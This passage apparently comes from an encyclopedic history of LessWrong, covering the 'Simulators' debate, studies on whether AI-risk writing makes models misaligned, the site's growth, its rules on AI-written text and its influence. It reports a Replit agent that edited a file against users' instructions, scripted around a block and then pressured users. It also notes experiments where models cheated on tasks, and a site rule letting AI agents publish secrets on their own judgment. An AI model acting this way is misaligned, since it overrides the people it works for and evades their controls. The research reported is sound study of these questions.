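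Beth Barnes, who had taken part in the MIRI Conversations, doubted that the frame adds much to saying that a model predicts the next token of its training data. She had met people who thought a good enough model could imitate a computer they wanted to hack and reveal its real passwords. She argued that a model prompted for the result of an experiment nobody has run may predict what somebody would have made up. She also described prompts that introduce a blog post and end with a question about what it says, but omit its text. Models often describe the missing post, probably because training documents have similar gaps. A fan of the simulator idea had told her that training could never fix this. She disagreed, because copying a quotation and inventing one are quite different operations inside the model.

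A later post, *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, supports the next-token view with reviews of nonexistent films that a model wrote in the voices of famously truthful characters. A faithful simulation of an honest person would admit to never having heard of the film. The next-token view explains the reviews better, because people who write film reviews have nearly always heard of the film.

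Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, defended the frame in a reply to Barnes. He thought that she knew language models well enough not to need it, but that it corrected two worse ideas. Some people on LessWrong treated GPT-3 as a rational agent, and many academics dismissed it as a "stochastic parrot" that repeats words without understanding. The frame explains how training on prediction could produce a detailed model of the world, and why behaviour changes so much with the prompt.

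Barnes and Greenblatt were more accurate about how the models work, and Chan was right about why people found the essay useful. janus came close to agreeing with both sides, writing in a self-review that "Simulators" mostly says "obvious and uncontroversial things". The self-review won a $100 prize in *The LessWrong 2022 Review*. The essay was third by votes at the end of nominations (RobertM 2023) and fifteenth of 168 posts in the final vote, which "AGI Ruin" won (*Voting Results for the 2022 Review*).

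### From the forum to the laboratories

Alexander brought the idea to a larger audience after ChatGPT came out. He had assumed that ChatGPT's extra training had turned a simulator into an oracle or a genie. He changed his mind after reading nostalgebraist, a blogger who described ChatGPT as GPT playing the character of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. But he wasn't sure this view gave alignment researchers anything they couldn't get from thinking about agents directly, since a simulated agent can have bad goals for the same reasons as any other agent.

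Some researchers cite janus directly. A paper at a 2023 symposium of AAAI, a scientific society for AI, calls the view "the simulator hypothesis" and reprints a diagram from a later post that janus co-wrote. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic (2026), argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It does not present this idea as new, and cites janus alongside academic papers by Jacob Andreas and by Murray Shanahan and colleagues.

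Other work only resembles the essay. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked inside several models for patterns of activity that correspond to different types of character. They found that the models can represent many personas but normally default to a helpful Assistant. This fits janus's picture well, but Andreas and Shanahan had published similar ideas by then, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that LessWrong was the source.

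The frame is harder to defend for models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its outputs. janus discussed this in the comments. Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model. If the original gives a text x the probability π₀(x) and the reward is r(x), the optimal new model produces x with a probability proportional to π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β). With β = 1, this is the same as giving the original model evidence about what sort of text it is in, much as a prompt does, so the result is still a simulator. But Anthropic had used β = 0.001, which is like counting the same evidence a thousand times. A model trained that hard may not act like any character in its training data.

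AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that this later training now matters most. The group, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", expected the share of computing used for training on reasoning problems to grow from at most a tenth to about half by 2026. The post describes an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file after its users had told it not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a script to get around the block and then tried to talk users into making the change. That looks more like the persistence Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted than like role-playing, though a defender of janus could say that the training had selected a stubborn character. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) concludes a LessWrong series that treats "tool", "agent" and "simulator" as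 different ways to think about the same models.

### Whether writing about misaligned AI makes models misaligned

If a language model learns its characters from text, it might learn to play a treacherous AI from stories about one, including those on LessWrong. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment that AI Futures Project summarises, researchers trained one copy of Claude on fake documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first copy cheated more, but the difference mostly disappeared after even simple further training on behaviour.

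Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea from the start of training. They write that the paper would not have existed without essays by janus and three other writers. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-humans, about 9% of the data. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

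The team then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios, and the team left out the rest to test whether any effect would extend to them.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
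| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The bad examples had no effect on the held-out scenarios, even though the team had written nearly 2,800 documents for each scenario it covered, far more than any forum would. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter also removed science fiction and news, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from writing on AI risk.

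All four models then went through the same training as chat assistants. When the team also instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned documents chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%. The model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model has already learned to represent. However, adding the bad examples only near the end of the first training caused a lasting increase in bad choices. Tice and colleagues concede that two-option questions are a crude test. The questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do, and a working agent might act differently.

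Cam, Puria and colleagues (2025) first posted these results on the Alignment Forum. *Alignment Pretraining* later appeared as a poster at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on as many misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training that might hide a difference. On the scenarios from Tice and colleagues, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on either kind of document behaved as well as the third copy or better, and on one test the misaligned documents helped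 more than the aligned ones. When the models worked as agents, with chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three did not differ significantly on average.

These results give people who write about AI risk little reason to stop. OpenAI tried only one kind of document and added it late, so earlier or more varied text could have a larger effect. Even then, as AI Futures Project points out, companies that train models could leave the harmful text out, which would be much easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the danger.

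## Growth after ChatGPT, AI-written submissions and evidence of influence

LessWrong gained many readers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising post by Lightcone Infrastructure from late 2024, reports that almost every measure of activity had grown four- or fivefold since 2017. Many measures peaked in 2023, which the post attributes to ChatGPT, "AGI Ruin" and a *Time* article by Yudkowsky. By then AI was the site's biggest topic.

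### Readers and submissions

In 2025 Lightcone counted 4.2 million LessWrong users and 22 million page views. It reported nearly twice as many users as in previous years and about 65% more visits and views. The growth may have been smaller, because a year earlier Lightcone had put annual traffic at around 3 million users and 20 million views. Compared with those rougher figures, users rose by 40% and views by 10%.

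Submissions grew faster than readership. The amount of new content more than tripled in 2025, and much of it broke the site's rules on AI-written text. The number of accepted posts grew far less. One user counted 507 in February 2026, compared with an average of about 354 a month in 2024.

Habryka estimates that chatbots send hundreds or thousands of people to LessWrong every day by recommending it as a good place to talk about AI. Chatbots also write much of what newcomers submit. Rejections jumped in March 2025, which Habryka blamed on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was notorious for flattering its users.

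In *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, Ruby Bloom (2026) ran 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users from each year through Pangram, the commercial AI detector that LessWrong uses. Pangram flagged 16% of the new users' posts from 2024 and 74% of those from 2026. For established users, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference of about three posts in samples this small.

The moderators started tightening the rules for newcomers in 2023. They raised the standard for a first contribution and limited how often people could write if readers had disliked their earlier posts. The site now tells new users that a first post is something like a job application. Readers who want to see less about AI can reduce or hide the topic in their homepage list.

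In 2025 the team also rebuilt its moderation tools, which cut the time spent on each batch of submissions by about 40%, and added a feed to the homepage. The old homepage listed recent comments in order, but Habryka, who reads the site for about two hours a day, found that this list no longer showed the interesting comments. The feed shows new and archived writing based on each reader's predicted interests. Habryka admits that it shows too many old posts and that nobody has found a good way to fit long comment threads into it.

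### The rules on AI-written text

In March 2025 LessWrong published its first policy on text written with language models. The policy barred first-time writers from using any such text. Established users could use it if they added significant value, vouched for every claim, spent at least a minute on every 50 words and avoided "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". Labelled AI text could go in a collapsible section without meeting these conditions, as long as the post made sense with the section closed.

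Part of the policy is also addressed to AI agents. An agent can normally post only with a human who puts in real work and vouches for the result. But if it has information that is not widely known and believes, after careful thought, that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future, it may post alone, "even if someone would prefer that it be kept secret". One reader wanted to extend this exception, which is still in force, to posts that would help animals or AIs.

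The rest of the policy lasted a year. In March 2026, LessWrong conceded that the rule about style had amounted to a ban, which moderators enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently" on existing ones. The new policy allows more AI text but requires authors to mark it. Text counts as LLM output if a model wrote it, even if a person then edited it, or if a model substantially revised a person's draft. Light editing by a model doesn't count, and neither does code. Authors may also use facts and arguments found with a model's help, but they must put them in their own words.

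LLM output on LessWrong goes in a special block that names the model. An automatic detector scores everything outside these blocks and rejects the post if the score is above a threshold. Established users had been exempt, but the team ended the exemption and lowered the threshold. A moderator will probably still reject a newcomer's first post if it consists mostly of AI blocks.

The reasoning behind the policy comes largely from "LLM-generated text is not testimony", a 2025 LessWrong post. It argues that readers care about the mind behind a piece of writing at least as much as the words, that a language model's text has no such mind behind it, and that people therefore shouldn't share it as though someone had written it. The policy's author thinks the argument works even for people who believe a model may have a mind, because it is enough that the text came from somebody other than the named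 author. For example, an author might write that a method failed twice, and a model might change this to say that it usually fails. A reader who asks the author to justify the stronger claim will then learn that the author isn't that confident.

Another moderator worried more than the policy's author that AI text would damage the site's culture, and for a slightly different reason. In this moderator's view, anyone who writes a sentence by hand implicitly vouches that it is interesting enough to include in the discussion, but a model can add twenty true sentences that nobody thought were worth including.

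### Authors who write with AI

Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher on the inner workings of AI models, often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of earlier writing, and edits the result. As Nanda read the policy, several popular posts written this way would have needed a label that readers take to mean "LLM slop which you should ignore". Nanda said the practical choice would have been to break the rule or publish elsewhere, and suggested a tag with several levels of AI involvement.

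A moderator replied that such a tag would defeat the purpose. Posts on LessWrong often report that something surprised the author or felt wrong, and readers can't tell from a label marking a post as half AI-written which of those experiences somebody had. Nanda then offered to vouch for the content of each post as fully as if no AI had helped write it. The moderators agreed that this was roughly the right standard but didn't trust people to apply it to themselves, and said that many high-karma users had misjudged it too.

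They settled the matter by treating dictation as writing. Habryka drew the line on editing somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. Nanda's posts were acceptable on this view, and the detector had given all of them a score of zero. This was sensible, but another user noticed that the written policy included no such rule and that the real rule seemed to be the detector, "including the one in his head". The post announcing the policy had defined "substantially" edited as "We'll know it when we see it."

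Many readers also complained that they could not see where the AI blocks began and ended, because only the typeface changed. Habryka had made the difference subtle on purpose, so that curious readers could check who wrote a passage and others would not be distracted. Others said that the best writing done with AI rarely divides into human and machine paragraphs. An essay against the policy argued that it would hurt people who write English as a second language, and that votes would deal with bad posts anyway. A moderator answered that the new rules were almost strictly more permissive than the old ones.

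Another user thought the site should judge AI-produced alignment research on its merits. Under the policy, a researcher has to get good work out of a model and then persuade people to read something labelled as AI, and the people best at the first task may be bad at the second. The user suggested letting trusted members stake karma on such work and lose it if they kept producing rubbish. A moderator pointed to the public list of rejected posts and asked whether LessWrong would be better with unmarked text of that kind. The moderator also said that models could not yet do alignment research cheaply without an expert to check it and write it up, and that if they ever could, people would have to rethink much more than a forum's rules.

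That was a reasonable reply in March 2026, but it gets weaker as models improve. The argument from testimony is strongest for opinions, reported experiences and degrees of confidence. It is much weaker for a proof or a dataset, which a reader can check without trusting anyone.

The policy also depends on a detector that doesn't flag human writing as AI text. In 2025 a moderator had expected AI text to become unrecognisable within months. Bloom tested Pangram on 1,226 passages written on LessWrong before 2020, chosen because they seemed likely to be mistaken for AI text. It flagged none of them, and none of another 631 from 2020 to 2022. If it wrongly flagged even one such passage in 400, the chance of it flagging none of the first group would be under 5% (0.9975¹²²⁶ ≈ 0.046). The test doesn't measure how much AI text Pangram misses, or how often it wrongly flags people who have picked up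 a chatbot's writing habits since 2022.

### A month of daily posts

Rules that keep bad writing off a site do little to attract good writing. In November 2025 Lightcone tried to encourage good writing with Inkhaven, a residency at Lighthaven, its conference campus in Berkeley. Forty-one writers paid to live there for the month and publish a blog post every day.

Residents wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. Their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 27.8 for everyone else's. They also wrote eleven of the top twenty posts, so a resident's post was about three times as likely as any other to reach the top twenty. Someone who had found the site "corporate" in September thought that it now covered a much broader range of subjects and that the best discussion had moved back from short notes to full posts.

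Selection probably explains some of the difference. Forty-one residents writing daily for a month would produce about 1,200 posts, so most never reached LessWrong, and the residents may have kept their weaker ones for their own blogs. Even so, their posts changed what people were reading on a site with millions of visitors.

### Evidence of influence

Much of the published case for LessWrong's influence comes from Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeals. Lightcone depends mainly on private donors, since most of the institutions that used to fund it no longer can or now give less. It expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, and by June of that year its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised.

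In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure judged that ideas from LessWrong had "clearly" and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which it listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. Lightcone was asking for donations, so it had an obvious reason to see things this way. The claim is plausible, but it doesn't specify which decisions would have been different without LessWrong. The appeal also quotes Matt Clifford, who helped prepare an international summit on AI safety and found that people in China sorted the risks much as a LessWrong post would. Clifford added that he didn't know how much of this was causal.

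Shah wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching material "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, said he would not be surprised if most people who entered the field in the year after Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post did so mainly because of it, a guess he based on occasional conversations.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, has better evidence. It asked people who it thought were doing especially promising work on global catastrophic risks what had helped them get there. About 200 answered in 2020 and 350 in 2023. For the first survey, it weighted the answers by how valuable it considered each person's work and compared them with each programme's cost. LessWrong cost $46 per point of impact, compared with $9 for SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme for school students,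 and $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

In the second survey, respondents picked the four influences that had mattered most to them. About 40, or roughly one in nine, named LessWrong apart from Yudkowsky's writing, and about 45 named Yudkowsky's writing. University groups had 90 mentions and 80,000 Hours had 125. Lightcone divided each organisation's mentions by its budget and came out slightly ahead of 80,000 Hours, but it called this calculation an abuse of numbers.

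Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, considered the surveys good evidence that LessWrong had affected the careers of people in AI safety. But the respondents were in the sample because things had gone well for them. Although the surveys asked about negative effects, Rose doubted that they captured these well. Someone whom the site had discouraged from pursuing AI safety would probably never have been invited to respond. Rose also said that a sceptic could accept all the results and still think the same discussions would have been better on another platform.

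In the 2024 appeal for three million dollars, Habryka wrote that the wider community around LessWrong has probably done about as much harm as good, "with unclear overall sign".

The writing on AI risk that reaches the most people now seems to appear outside LessWrong. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", its scenario of how AI might overtake people within a few years, on a website that Lightcone designed and built. About 5 million people visited the site that year, more than visited LessWrong. They viewed two pages each on average, compared with five on LessWrong, but spent some 745,000 hours there. Lightcone's estimate for all of LessWrong a year earlier comes to 200,000 hours. Two YouTube videos about the scenario together had about 13 million views, and the US vice president read the scenario itself. Lightcone gives itself around 30% of the credit, mostly for the design,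 and also worked on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

The forum still matters because people first worked out many of the arguments there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", had been posting forecasts on LessWrong for years, and other users had criticised them. But a website written for a general audience can reach more people in a few months than the forum does in a year. Habryka thinks the effect of "AI 2027" was probably good, but he calls its forecasts too aggressive and admits that the benefit is "certainly not obvious".

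### Insularity and politics

Researchers outside this community have often distrusted it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* credits LessWrong with detailed, good-faith discussion at a speed that journals can't match. But it describes a field whose members live, work and socialise together in a few places, and may mistake agreement among friends for evidence. Transformer is itself fairly close to the community, as its main funder is Coefficient Giving. The article quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who warned on LessWrong that unsupported claims, such as the claim that AIs will be rational agents, lead established academics to place its users at "the peak of 'mount stupid'". When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them,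 they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

*AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble* argues that a community centred on Berkeley drives away classical liberals, conservatives who care about the rule of law, and "boring institutionalists", whose instincts it will need if it wants governments to act.

*Our current big stupid* says that people worried about AI spent ten years trying to stop dangerous AI by researching how to build AI, thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban, and were then unprepared when the public turned out to be receptive. Its author complains that almost every LessWrong post about AI still analyses AI, and almost none works out what governments could do if 40% of the public became seriously alarmed. The post suggests studying the supply chain for chips, which are far harder to make than enriched uranium.

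One defender answered that Scott Alexander, the economist Robin Hanson and Zvi Mowshowitz had all written on the site, and that no public forum had a better record on policy. A critic who had called LessWrong a poor place for policy discussions then narrowed the claim, saying only that they were rare there. Others said that before ChatGPT no politician would have listened, and that a turn to politics would drive out people trying to see AI clearly and replace them with activists.

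The narrower claim is right, and the frontpage rules help explain why, because they keep Mowshowitz's newsletters, the defenders' best current example, off the default homepage. The rules allow posts that make a general demand, such as the worldwide halt in *The Problem*, but mostly exclude posts about the bills and negotiations a government would need to act on that demand.

Richard Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2021, later found LessWrong a poor place to think about politics. He compared its users to the machine learning researchers of the 2010s, who would admit in conversation that AI might become dangerous and then go back to work as if it couldn't. Commenters replied that Ngo's political posts bundled many contentious claims and left out the evidence. Ngo agreed that the thinking was sloppy, and said this was a consequence of exploring quickly.

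Stricter moderation makes it harder for outsiders to join these arguments. In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?*, published in November, Isha Yiras Hashem (2026) called the site a "walled garden" and preferred a smaller forum that wouldn't hide a post for not looking impressive. Hashem wrote the complaint without AI, and the moderators approved it. Hashem acknowledged in a note at the top that this somewhat undermined the argument.
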